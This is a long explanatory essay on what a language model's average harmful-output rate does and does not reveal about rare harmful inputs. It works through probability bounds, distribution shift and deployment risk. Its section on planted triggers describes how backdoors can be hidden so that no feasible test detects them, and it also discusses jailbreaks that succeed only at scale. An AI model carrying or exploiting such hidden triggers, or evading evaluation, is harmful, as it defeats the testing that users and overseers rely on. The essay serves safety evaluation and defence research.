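# Average Harmful-Output Rates and the Existence of Rare Harmful Inputs

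## What does an average harmful-output rate measure, and what is a harmful input?

A language model is a computer program that continues a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers train such models to refuse dangerous requests and avoid other harmful conduct. Before releasing a model, they test it by giving it a set of inputs, labelling each output harmful or harmless, and computing the harmful fraction. That fraction estimates the model's average harmful-output rate. The average does not directly measure the model's worst behaviour, since a model with an average rate of one in a million could still produce harmful outputs almost every time on some input.

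This becomes a practical problem because tests are much smaller than deployments. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a typical evaluation set has hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions every day. If a model fails once in a million queries on average, a test of 5,000 prompts has a 99.5% chance of showing no failures, but a billion queries will produce about a thousand. Anthropic's summary of the research for general readers, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, gives the example of a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals) that seems useless after thousands of attempts in a test but works after a million attempts in real use.

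Such a record could come from a model that has a very small chance of producing harmful output on each input, or from one that produces none on nearly all inputs but does so every time on a few that the testers happened not to try.

### The input distribution and the judge

An average harmful-output rate is taken over an input distribution, written D, which gives the probability that each possible input turns up in a test or in use. An input is everything the model reads before it answers: the user's message, any earlier conversation, and the system prompt, in which a developer gives the model its standing instructions. For a shop's chatbot, D gives a high probability to "where is my parcel?" and a very low one to questions about explosives.

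Researchers sometimes choose an artificial D so that they know it exactly. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) drew each input token independently, producing inputs such as strings of random hexadecimal characters and jumbles of English words. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation method instead takes recent conversations between users and an older model, replaces the older model's reply with one written by the candidate model, and counts how often undesired behaviour appears. In a similar exercise, OpenAI had each of five of its models regenerate the final reply in roughly 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

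The same model can have a different average under each choice of D. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI's paper on the method, compares its forecasts of misbehaviour in real use with other forecasts, including some based on deliberately challenging prompts. The forecasts from simulated conversations were substantially better than the others for behaviours whose frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Difficult prompts are useful for finding failures, but the failure rate on them is an average over a different D from that of real use.

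A judge must also decide which outputs are harmful. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) allows the judge to be a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. In the WildChat exercise, the judge was itself a language model, which graded replies against 19 categories of misconduct. If a judge gives a score instead of a verdict, the researcher must choose a cut-off. Judges make mistakes, which matter more when failures are rarer, but the definitions take the judge's verdict as given.

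### From one input to the average

Ask a chatbot the same question twice and it will usually give two different answers. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Whether the finished answer is harmful is therefore a matter of chance even when the question stays the same. Jones and colleagues define the elicitation probability of an input as the probability that one sampled output shows the behaviour in question. For an input x:

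p(x) = the probability that the judge labels one sampled output to x harmful.

If a tester samples 10,000 answers to a single request and the judge labels three of them harmful, the estimate of p(x) is 0.0003. The average harmful-output rate, μ, is the mean of p(x) over D:

μ = Σ D(x) · p(x), where the sum runs over all possible inputs.

A chatbot might receive three kinds of input. Ordinary questions make up 99% of D and never get a harmful answer. Requests for medical advice make up 0.9%, with p(x) = 0.001, and queries with a certain odd phrasing make up the remaining 0.1%, with p(x) = 0.2. Then μ = 0.009 × 0.001 + 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.000209, or about one harmful answer per 4,800 queries. This is also the chance that a single answer to a fresh query from D is harmful.

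μ depends on both the random draw of the input and the random sampling of the output. Nazeri and colleagues criticize earlier work on rare outputs, including Wu and Hilton's, for dealing only with the draw of the prompt. They instead bound p(x) for one fixed prompt, which leaves out D. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* and observe that most safety evaluations vary the inputs but sample only one or a few outputs for each.

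Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so in theory it removes chance from the output. (It corresponds to setting temperature, the parameter that controls randomness, to 0.) The model then has one output for each input, so p(x) is either 0 or 1, and μ is the probability that D assigns to the inputs that fail. Wu and Hilton use this setting, as does the more recent *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026).

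In practice, a server can give different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature 0. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines ran one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different completions. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". The main cause was the load on the server, which affects how many requests it processes together in a batch. Batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding errors. When the company made the arithmetic independent of batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

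Testing with greedy decoding can also miss harmful answers that a model might give when sampled. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) put 100 harmful requests to four models, none of which gave a harmful answer under greedy decoding. They then followed the more probable alternative continuations and added up the probability of the harmful ones. The totals differed between models by two orders of magnitude, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at 0.004 and Mistral-7B-Instruct at 0.211. Because the method discards improbable continuations, it can miss some of the harmful probability.

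Angell and colleagues found the same thing by sampling 10,000 answers at temperature 1 to each of 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard test set. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests, compared with 1.6% under greedy decoding. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 17.9% and 0.3%. A request counts toward the 74.0% if even one of its 10,000 answers is harmful, so the figure is not a harmful-output rate. It does show that p(x) was above zero for most of these requests, though for some it may be one in 10,000 or lower.

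The value of p(x) depends on the sampling settings as well as the model. For one prompt and one model, Nazeri and colleagues observed no harmful outputs at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0. A developer who changes the temperature therefore has to measure p(x) again.

### When an input counts as harmful

An input x is harmful if p(x) ≥ τ, where τ is a chosen threshold. The definition needs a threshold because practically every input has p(x) above zero under ordinary random sampling. The model gives every token some probability, and some sequences of tokens are harmful answers. Without a threshold, nearly all inputs would count as harmful and the term would be useless. In the chatbot example, the odd phrasing has p(x) = 0.2, so it is a harmful input at τ = 0.1 but not at τ = 0.5.

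The right value of τ depends on the setting. Jones and colleagues try values from 0.1 to 0.9 for requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. In their experiments with two-option questions they use 0.5, because above that point the model favours the misaligned option. A much lower threshold makes sense where a single disclosure would be a disaster.

In this definition, "harmful" describes what the model does, regardless of the user's intent. A request for bomb-making instructions is not a harmful input if the model almost always refuses it, but a polite question about gardening would be one if the model responded with abuse nine times in ten.

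### Four questions about a low average

It is easy to run together four questions about a model with a small μ:

1. How likely is the next query to fail? The answer is μ, by definition.
2. How likely is at least one failure in n queries? If the queries are independent draws from D, each one passes with probability 1 − μ, and the answer is 1 − (1 − μ)ⁿ.
3. How likely is at least one harmful input among n drawn? This depends on the probability q that D puts on inputs with p(x) ≥ τ. The answer is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.
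4. Does any harmful input exist at all? That is, does p(x) reach τ for even one of the N possible inputs?

Jones and colleagues call q the "behavior frequency," though their definition uses a strict inequality at the threshold. Their "worst-query risk" is the largest p(x) among the n inputs drawn, so the draw includes a harmful input exactly when this risk is at least τ. Their "aggregate risk" is the probability of at least one failure given the n inputs, which is 1 minus the product of the factors 1 − p(x) for those inputs. Its average over draws is 1 − (1 − μ)ⁿ, because the mean of a product of independent factors is the product of their means.

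The chance of at least one failure also differs from the expected number of failures, and even specialists can confuse the two. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues consider a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million probability of harm. They approximate the chance of at least one harmful output by multiplying the number of queries by that probability, which gives 1. That is the expected number of harmful outputs per day, but the chance of at least one is about 63%.

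Whether a harmful input exists, by contrast, is not a matter of chance. Once training is over and the developer has fixed the sampling parameters, p(x) has a definite value for every x, and either at least one of those values reaches τ or none does. Asking for the probability that a harmful input exists is like asking for the probability that a particular printed book contains a misprint, when the book either contains one or doesn't.

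"The probability that a harmful input exists" can be interpreted in two ways. It can mean the probability of finding a harmful input in n draws from D, which can be very small even if thousands of such inputs exist. It can also mean an evaluator's degree of belief that the model has a harmful input somewhere. An evaluator might be 95% confident of this after studying similar models, but that number depends on the evaluator's evidence and assumptions and can't be calculated from μ alone. μ also excludes any input to which D gives probability zero, while someone asking whether a harmful input exists may want to include those.

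### Two models with the same average

Let D be uniform over a very large set of inputs. Model A has p(x) = 0.0001 on every input, while model B has p(x) = 1 on one input in 10,000 and p(x) = 0 on the rest. Both have μ = 0.0001, and for both the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 fresh queries is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A tester who sends each input only once and counts failures cannot tell the models apart, however long the test runs, because each query to either model fails independently with probability 0.0001.

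The two models behave differently when the same input is sent more than once. Suppose a tester picks one input at random and samples 10,000 outputs for it. With Model A, the probability that at least one output is harmful is 63%, whichever input was picked. With Model B, that probability is only 0.01%, the chance of picking a failing input, but if the tester does pick one, all 10,000 outputs are harmful. The expected number of harmful outputs is 1 for both models.

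| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| The next query fails | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| At least one failure in 10,000 fresh queries | 63% | 63% |
| At least one failure in 10,000 repeats of one random input | 63% | 0.01% |
| At least one harmful input (τ = 0.5) among 10,000 drawn | 0% | 63% |
| A harmful input (τ = 0.5) exists | No | Yes |

Both models are simplified extremes, and real models have uneven rates that fall somewhere between them. But the situation in Model A does occur in practice. Jones and colleagues found that the aggregate risk over many queries could be high even when no individual query had a high elicitation probability. Under perfectly greedy decoding, p(x) can only be 0 or 1, so Model A is impossible and any failures must follow the pattern of Model B.

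The distinction matters most when D changes. Model A's average is 0.0001 under every input distribution, while Model B's can be anything from 0 to 1, depending on how much probability falls on the inputs that fail. This worry motivates Wu and Hilton's work, since very rare inputs can become much more likely when the distribution shifts, especially if an adversary chooses the shift. A user who learns one of Model B's failing inputs and sends nothing else gets a harmful answer every time.

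## Can a low average rule out a harmful input?

A low average limits the total probability of harmful inputs under D, but it almost never rules them out. Both points follow from the formula for μ, which sums D(x) · p(x) over all inputs. No term is negative, so no term or group of terms can exceed μ.

### The share of harmful inputs

As before, q is the total probability that D gives to inputs with p(x) ≥ τ. Each of these inputs has an elicitation probability of at least τ, so together they contribute at least τ · q to μ. The other inputs contribute zero or more. It follows that τ · q ≤ μ, or

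q ≤ μ/τ.

This is Markov's inequality. For any quantity that is never negative, the chance that it reaches τ is at most its mean divided by τ. If μ = 0.00001 and τ = 0.5, harmful inputs make up at most 0.00002 of D, or 2 in 100,000.

The accuracy of the bound depends on the threshold. In the earlier chatbot example (μ = 0.000209), p(x) was 0.001 for 0.9% of inputs and 0.2 for another 0.1%.

| Threshold τ | Largest share allowed by μ/τ | True share |
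|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.10% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.21% | 0.1% |
| 0.001 | 20.9% | 1% |
| 0.0001 | no limit (209%) | 1% |

The bound is nearly exact at τ = 0.2 because almost all of μ comes from inputs with a harmful-output rate of exactly 0.2. It gives no information when τ is at or below μ, so an evaluator who sets a very low threshold needs an even lower average for the bound to be useful.

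The inequality also works in reverse, so if q is known, μ must be at least τ · q. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, estimated such a share for five open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). Their program explores the possible replies to a prompt, starting with the most probable, and updates upper and lower limits on the probability of a reply that breaks a rule. It labels the prompt risky once the lower limit is above a threshold. The researchers drew prompts from a distribution of adversarial system prompts wrapped around the same request. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of that distribution was risky for every model and every task, which covered privacy leaks, insecure code and toxic text. The average rate on those prompts must therefore be at least 0.42 times the threshold. Because the prompts were adversarial, we can infer little from this figure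 about the average in ordinary use.

### A single input

The term for one input, D(x) · p(x), cannot exceed μ either, so

p(x) ≤ μ/D(x).

The average therefore rules out a harmful input only if its probability under D is greater than μ/τ. With μ = 0.00001 and τ = 0.5, the input has to make up more than one query in 50,000. If "where is my parcel?" accounts for 1% of a shop's queries, its elicitation probability is at most 0.001. For a question that makes up one query in ten million, the formula gives an upper limit of 100, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

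Fewer than τ/μ inputs can pass this check, because each needs a probability above μ/τ and the probabilities in D add up to 1. In this example, fewer than 50,000 inputs can pass, however many the model can accept. Many real inputs would have probabilities far below μ/τ, since a long conversation is unlikely to recur word for word.

Grouping similar inputs helps a little. If a group has total probability g, its average rate is at most μ/g, so a topic that accounts for 5% of queries has an average rate of at most 20μ. But this bounds only the topic's average, and the model could still produce harmful output every time on one rare question within the topic.

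A mean cannot exceed the largest value it averages, so some input always has p(x) ≥ μ. If μ is at least τ, a harmful input must exist. If μ is less than τ times the smallest positive probability in D, no input that D can produce is harmful. Between these two values, a harmful input may or may not exist, because the model might have p(x) = μ on every input or concentrate its failures on the rarest one. For 1,000 equally likely inputs and τ = 0.5, this range runs from 0.0005 to 0.5.

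### How many inputs there are

Suppose D is uniform over N inputs and the outputs are deterministic, so that the model fails on each input either always or never. Then μ is the number of failing inputs divided by N. Its smallest positive value is 1/N, so it rules out a harmful input only if it is 0. Under these conditions, even an average of one in a million proves that the model always fails on at least one input.

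A tester can find out whether μ is zero if the possible inputs form a fixed list. If customers can send a chatbot only 1,000 fixed questions, the tester sends all 1,000 and checks the answers, since the last could be harmful even if the other 999 pass. Computer scientists study the same problem as computing the OR function, which equals 1 if at least one of n hidden bits is 1. Hamoudi (2025), in *A Brief Introduction to Quantum Query Complexity*, notes that reading all n bits always suffices. According to *One Complexity Theorist's View of Quantum Computing*, an ordinary computer needs a number of queries proportional to n in the worst case.

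When outputs are random, even a closed menu takes more queries to check. An input with p(x) ≥ 0.5 has less than one chance in a million of producing no harmful output in 20 samples, so 20 samples of each input, or 20,000 queries in total, would give good evidence about the whole menu at that threshold. At τ = 0.001, the same confidence about each input takes about 13,800 samples per input, or nearly 14 million queries in total.

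This approach is impossible for free text. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows (10⁵)²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ different prompts of 20 tokens. If all of them were equally likely and the average failure rate were one in a trillion, 10⁸⁸ prompts would fail. A tester who had sent a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have tried about 4 × 10²⁶ prompts. Even the small research models that Wu and Hilton studied have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, which allows about 10⁹⁸ strings of 21 tokens, the shortest length they used.

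A good estimate of the average may also fail to settle whether a harmful input exists. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of a function with N possible inputs that is equally likely to be 0 on every input or 1 on exactly one, where it is computationally hard to work out which. A reasonable estimate of the function's average is 1/(2N), although the true average is either 0 or 1/N. When N is large, someone with this estimate expects an extremely low failure rate but still thinks there is a 50% chance that a failing input exists.

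### When the users change

So far D has stayed fixed. Suppose that a developer measures μ on one population of users and then releases the model to another, whose inputs follow a distribution D′. Let C be a number such that the new users are at most C times as likely as D to send any given input, so D′(x) ≤ C · D(x) for every x. Their average rate is

μ′ = Σ D′(x) · p(x) ≤ C · Σ D(x) · p(x) = Cμ.

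If C = 10 and μ = 0.00001, the new users get a harmful answer to at most one query in 10,000. This bound also follows from an identity that Wu and Hilton use to estimate rare failures. They sample from one distribution and weight each result by the ratio of its probabilities under the two distributions. If that ratio never exceeds C, the average can grow by at most a factor of C.

The new average depends on which inputs become more common. In the chatbot example, suppose the odd phrasing rises from 0.1% of queries to 5%, and all other queries shrink in proportion. Then C = 50, the bound is about 0.0105, and the true new average is about 0.0100. If requests for medical advice grow fifty-fold instead, from 0.9% to 45%, the bound is the same but the true new average is only about 0.0006. The developer cannot distinguish these cases using only μ and C.

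If a user sends only one chosen input x, then D′(x) = 1. The smallest C that works is 1/D(x), and the bound becomes μ/D(x), the same as for a single input. If D gives x a probability of zero, no finite C exists and μ places no limit on what happens. C can also be large when x is only a small share of queries. If a jailbreak had a probability of 10⁻¹² in the original D and then spreads until it makes up one query in 1,000, C is a billion, and an average of 0.00001 gives no useful limit.

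The inputs a model receives in use can differ from its test inputs even when no one is attacking it. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a language model tested on very little toxic language, though some users address it in toxic language most of the time. A self-driving car tested almost entirely on clear roads has the same problem if its owner lives somewhere snowy.

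Srivastava also proves a limit on how well any method can estimate the new users' rate from test results. Suppose one kind of input makes up one in 100,000 test inputs but half of what the new users send. One model never fails, and another fails on every input of that kind and no others. Their rates for the new users are 0% and 50%, but a test of 10,000 random inputs has about a 90% chance of including no inputs of that kind and so producing the same results for both. Srivastava's formula implies that any estimation method will be wrong by at least 11 percentage points on average for at least one of the two models. The bound Cμ is exact for the failing model, since C = 50,000 and μ = 0.00001 give 0.5, but a tester who has seen no failures does not know μ.

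A tester might make D very broad. The Alignment Research Center points out that a uniform distribution over all inputs is guaranteed to include a catastrophic input if one exists, but that such inputs may be highly unrealistic and may represent only a small fraction of those likely to come up in practice. With 10¹⁰⁰ equally likely prompts, the single-input bound also requires the average to be below τ × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to rule out a harmful input.

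Wu and Hilton suggest using a broad distribution for a narrower purpose, to detect a model that behaves well in training but badly once deployed. They propose choosing a distribution D that gives some probability to every input the model might meet in deployment, then estimating whether the model would ever behave catastrophically on inputs drawn from D. They note that catastrophe must be defined so strictly that a model could not meet the definition by accident. Otherwise, harmless models would also show a positive rate.

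### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose a tester sends a million inputs to a model and sees no harmful output. For any input the tester did not send, there could be a second model that behaves identically except that it always produces harmful output on that input. The second model would have passed the same test. Choosing each input based on earlier answers doesn't help, because both models give the same answers at every step. A finite test that finds no harmful output therefore can't rule out a harmful input unless it covers every input the model accepts.

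*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) proves a version of this for computer programs. One of its examples is a program that returns 0 within three steps on every input except one, on which it runs forever. For any finite set of test inputs, the exception can be an input outside that set.

The argument is much older than language models. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, considered a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. It had 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications to perform, and although each took only tens of microseconds, testing them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would carry out almost none of these multiplications in its lifetime, but its users still needed every one to be correct, because nobody knew in advance which ones they would ask for. From this Dijkstra drew his well-known conclusion that testing can show the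 presence of bugs but never their absence. (A menu short enough to test in full is the exception, at least when outputs are deterministic.)

This argument is not evidence that a particular model has an isolated failure. The second model in the argument is a logical possibility, and a network of fixed size cannot compute every function. It is reasonable to expect a model that refuses a thousand versions of a request to refuse the next one too, but this expectation depends on an assumption about how models generalize, which the tester has to defend separately. Angell and colleagues found that small changes to an input could shift the distribution of a model's outputs, so results from neighbouring prompts are weaker evidence than they may seem. μ also does not measure how close the nearest failure is to an ordinary prompt.

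*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacks the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims without detection. The reviewers object that black-box tests, which examine only behaviour, cannot give enough assurance for a system that could cause severe harm. Such systems typically need failure probabilities of around 10⁻⁹, and the reviewers know of no method that has demonstrated this for conventional safety-critical systems by black-box testing alone. Proving that no harmful input exists would be harder still, because that standard only limits the rate of failure.

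Dijkstra proposed using the mechanism's internal structure to show that it was correct, instead of treating it as a black box. The method of Wadhwa and colleagues does this to a small extent for language models, since it reads the model's token probabilities instead of waiting for a harmful reply to appear. This gives firm limits for each prompt they examine. They still rely on a sample of prompts to cover the rest of the distribution, so their result concerns the share of risky prompts and leaves open whether a harmful input exists.

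### Planted triggers

A failure on a few rare inputs can also be deliberate. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious developer can give some classifiers triggers that no computationally feasible test can detect. The triggering inputs must have a vanishingly small probability under D, or the classifier's accuracy would visibly drop. As D(x) shrinks towards zero, the single-input bound μ/D(x) stops limiting p(x), so an attacker can make p(x) equal to 1 with almost no effect on the average.

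Later work has found defences by giving the defender more information or restricting the attacker. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), the defender receives a complete description of the model and one input, and must decide whether that input is a trigger. The attacker must change the model's answer on a randomly chosen trigger while changing its answers on at most a fraction ε of D. A defender with unlimited computing power succeeds almost every time if ε is small enough compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of functions is.

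Rarity helps the defender in this setting, because random samples almost always show the model's original behaviour and the defender can use them to predict what the answer should have been. But large neural networks are so flexible that ε would have to be extremely small. The researchers also show that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for the whole class of polynomial-size circuits, which covers almost any practical program.

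Defenders can sometimes remove a trigger without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. Their example is a program that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, a user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so repeating the procedure with new values of u and taking the most common result gives the correct sum with high probability.

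This method turns a low average error into reliability on every input, which μ alone cannot provide. It works because addition lets the user replace a chosen question with random ones and combine their answers to recover the original answer. The paper extends the method to tasks where the true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain other well-structured functions. It has no obvious equivalent for chatbot requests, because nobody knows how to split an arbitrary question into random ones whose answers combine into the right reply.

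The most recent reply, Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), considers an attacker who can affect the model only through the labels of its training examples. For the trigger to work, the model must learn from those labels a rule for which inputs set it off. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training procedure and learn the rule too, so the attacker cannot make the rule cryptographically hard to recover. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no trigger was both effective and impossible for the defender to reconstruct.

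Kaneko's result does not cover attackers who edit a model's weights directly. It is also about reconstructing a trigger rule, not discovering that a model has one. To reconstruct the rule, the defender needs labelled examples of inputs that set off the trigger, and an evaluator whose only evidence is a clean test has no such examples.

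## How likely is at least one failure in many queries?

A low average rate of harmful outputs limits the chance that a deployment of a given size produces at least one, though it rarely shows whether a harmful input exists. That chance is at most the number of queries times the average rate. This bound holds whether or not failures are independent, and it is close to the true chance when they are independent and rare.

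### The first-moment bound

Let K be the number of harmful outputs in n queries. K is a whole number, so it is at least 1 whenever it is not 0. Let I equal 1 if there is at least one failure and 0 if there are none. I is never larger than K, because both are 0 when nothing fails, and otherwise I is 1 and K is at least 1. The mean of I therefore cannot exceed the mean of K, written E[K]. Since the mean of I is the probability of at least one failure,

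P(K ≥ 1) ≤ E[K].

A query from D fails with probability μ, so it adds μ to the expected number of failures. With n queries, E[K] = nμ and

P(K ≥ 1) ≤ nμ.

This is called the first-moment bound because "first moment" is another name for the mean. The lecture notes *First and second moment methods* derive it by setting the threshold in Markov's inequality to 1. It is also called the union bound because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities.

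The bound doesn't require the queries to be independent. Expected values add even when the quantities are dependent, so two queries have 2μ expected failures whether they fail separately or always together. If failure rates differ between queries, for example because some users have a higher average than others, the sum of the queries' rates replaces nμ.

A developer can use the bound to set a target for the average failure rate. An average of one in 100 million guarantees at most a 1% chance of any failure in a million queries. For a billion queries, the same guarantee requires an average of one in 100 billion. Both guarantees assume that the average is correct for the users who actually send the queries.

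Each query has probability q of being a harmful input, so the chance that a deployment receives at least one in n queries is at most nq. Because q is at most μ/τ, this chance is at most nμ/τ. With μ = 0.000001, τ = 0.5 and 100,000 queries, the limit is 20%.

### Independent queries

If the queries are independent draws from D and the model answers each once, the exact chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − μ)ⁿ. When μ is small, this is very close to 1 − e^(−nμ), where e is about 2.718. For an average rate of one in a million, the bound and the exact chance compare as follows.

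| Queries n | First-moment bound nμ | Exact chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0009995 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.632 |
| 10,000,000 | 10 (no information) | 0.99995 |

The bound overestimates the chance of at least one failure because it is the expected number of failures, which counts a deployment more than once if it has several. At 100,000 queries, this makes little difference because few deployments have more than one failure. At a million, about 37% of deployments have no failures, 37% have exactly one and 26% have more. At ten million, the bound gives no information, but the exact formula shows that only about one deployment in 22,000 would have no failures.

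*ERRORQUAKE* (2026) graded the errors of open-weight models by severity and converted the results into expected errors per million queries. In the most severe category, "catastrophic", Qwen3-Next-80B and Llama-4-Maverick had about 3,000 errors per million queries, while Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B had about 53,000 to 63,000. A severe error is not necessarily a harmful output, but the arithmetic is the same. At 3,000 per million, the bound passes 1 after 334 queries, and at 63,000, after 16. For ten independent queries, the bound and the exact chance of at least one error are both about 3% at the lower rate, but 63% and 48% at the higher rate.

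The exact formula contains μ but not the individual values of p(x). Each fresh query fails independently with probability μ, so the number of failures in n queries is distributed like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability μ. Two models with the same μ therefore have the same chance of any given number of failures, even if p(x) varies differently across their inputs.

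This also means that making a model's behaviour more even without lowering μ doesn't reduce the chance of a failure in fresh queries. If the model fails every time on one input in a million, spreading the same total risk evenly over all inputs leaves the figures in the table unchanged.

The spread does still affect the chance of receiving a harmful input, which depends on q.

### Reused inputs

The spread of p(x) affects the chance of at least one failure when queries repeat inputs. The earlier Model A fails with probability 0.0001 on every input, while Model B always fails on one input in 10,000. If a company draws 100 inputs from D and sends each one 100 times, the expected number of failures across the 10,000 queries is 1 for both models.

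For Model A, the chance of at least one failure is still 63%. For Model B, it is only about 1%, the chance that the 100 inputs include one that fails. The company is much less likely to see a failure with Model B, but if it does, it will see many, because the same input fails all 100 times. This difference is greatest when every query repeats a single input.

Jones and colleagues encountered this effect in their simulations. They generated 100,000 queries about each dangerous substance, then simulated deployments of up to 500,000 queries by sampling from that pool with replacement. They acknowledge in a footnote that this slightly underestimates the aggregate risk for deployments of more than 100,000 queries.

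For a pool with average rate μₛ, the chance of at least one failure in n queries is exactly 1 − (1 − μₛ)ⁿ. This chance rises more and more slowly as μₛ grows, so an unusually risky pool raises it by less than a pool that is unusually safe by the same amount lowers it. The average over many pools therefore underestimates the chance for fresh queries.

Avoiding repeats can have the opposite effect. Suppose D is uniform over 10,000 inputs and Model B fails on one of them. A company that draws 10,000 inputs at random with replacement has a 63% chance of seeing a failure. If it instead sends every input once in random order, it is certain to see exactly one. In both cases, each query has a one-in-10,000 chance of being the failing input, and the expected number of failures is 1. The first-moment bound is exact here when each input is sent once.

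### Correlated users

Users often copy prompts from each other, so their inputs are not independent, and the wording they copy can greatly affect how many harmful answers they receive. Angell and colleagues rewrote harmful requests without trying to make them more effective, then estimated p(x) for each version. For the original wording of one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer with probability 9.3 × 10⁻⁷. For the riskiest of 25 rewrites, the estimate was 0.19. A hundred users who copied the original wording would receive about 0.0001 harmful answers on average, while a hundred who copied the riskiest rewrite would receive 19.

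The system that serves the model can also make failures correlated. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, estimates failure rates by sending the same prompts many times. Multiplying the estimated rate by the number of queries gives the expected number of failures in use. Broadwater treats each response as an independent trial but calls this a practical approximation, since shared model state, temporary effects in the serving system and rate limits can make responses depend on one another.

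Broadwater warns that ignoring such links when inferring a failure rate from a test may make estimates of uncertainty too optimistic. If the rate is already known and failures tend to occur together, assuming independence instead overstates the chance of at least one failure.

Weak dependence between neighbouring queries may not change the chance of at least one failure much. Suppose a million queries arrive as 500,000 conversations of two queries each. Every query has an overall one-in-a-million chance of failing, but if the first query in a conversation fails, the second has a 50% chance of failing too. Each conversation then has a 1.5-in-a-million chance of containing a failure, and the chance of at least one failure across the deployment is 53%, compared with 63% if the queries were independent.

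Arratia, Goldstein and Gordon describe a general way to check such cases, the Chen-Stein method. It gives an upper limit on the error from approximating a count of dependent events with a Poisson distribution, which is the usual approximation for counts of rare independent events. When each event depends on only a few others, calculating the limit takes about as much work as finding the mean of the count and the mean of its square. In the conversation example, this requires working out how often both queries in a conversation fail.

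### One particular set of queries

A developer may want to know the risk for a set of queries that users have already sent. The inputs x₁, …, xₙ are then fixed, and only the outputs are random. If the model answers each query once and independently, the chance of at least one failure, called the aggregate risk, is 1 − (1 − p(x₁)) ⋯ (1 − p(xₙ)).

For 10,000 queries to Model A, the aggregate risk is 63% whatever the inputs are. For Model B, it is 100% if the set includes a failing input and 0% if it doesn't. The average over all possible sets is 63% for both models. Because the risk can vary between sets, Jones and colleagues simulated ten different sets of queries for each combination of test size and deployment size.

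Most of the difference in aggregate risk between sets comes from S, the sum of p(x) over a set's queries, which is the expected number of failures. The aggregate risk is at most S, by the first-moment bound, and at least 1 − e^(−S), because 1 − p is never greater than e^(−p). If S = 0.1, the risk is between 9.5% and 10%, whether 100,000 queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of failing or a single query has a 10% chance. If S = 1, the range is wider, from 63% when the risk is spread over very many queries to 100% when one query is certain to fail.

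### How loose the bound can be

Deployments with no failures add nothing to E[K]. The expected number of failures is therefore the chance of having any, multiplied by the average number in the deployments that have some:

E[K] = P(K ≥ 1) · E[K given K ≥ 1].

Dividing by the last term gives

P(K ≥ 1) = E[K] / E[K given K ≥ 1].

The first-moment bound equals the true probability of at least one failure multiplied by E[K given K ≥ 1], the expected number of failures in deployments that have any. For independent queries, this factor is about 1.05 when nμ = 0.1, because a deployment with one failure rarely has another, and about 1.58 when nμ = 1.

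Clustering can make the factor much larger. Suppose a model receives 100,000 queries in each deployment. In one deployment in 10,000, a jailbreak spreads among users, and 1,000 of them send it and receive a harmful answer. There are no other failures. The expected number of failures per deployment is 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1, so the average rate is one in a million, as in the table above. The first-moment bound gives a 10% chance of at least one failure, and the formula for independent queries gives 9.5%. The true chance is 0.1/1,000 = 0.0001, or 0.01%. The bound is 1,000 times too high because failures occur in batches of 1,000.

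Over many deployments, a model with clustered failures produces as many harmful answers as one with independent failures, so it is not safer in every sense. If a single harmful answer would be a disaster, a developer should prefer clustered failures because they make a disaster much less likely. If the harm grows with the number of users who receive dangerous information, the expected harm is the same, and 1,000 harmful answers at once may be harder to contain than failures that occur one at a time.

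A developer who can identify batches can count them instead of individual failures. The expected number of batches in the example is 0.0001, so applying the first-moment bound to batches gives the true chance. Counting batches requires knowing what links the failures, which cannot be determined from μ.

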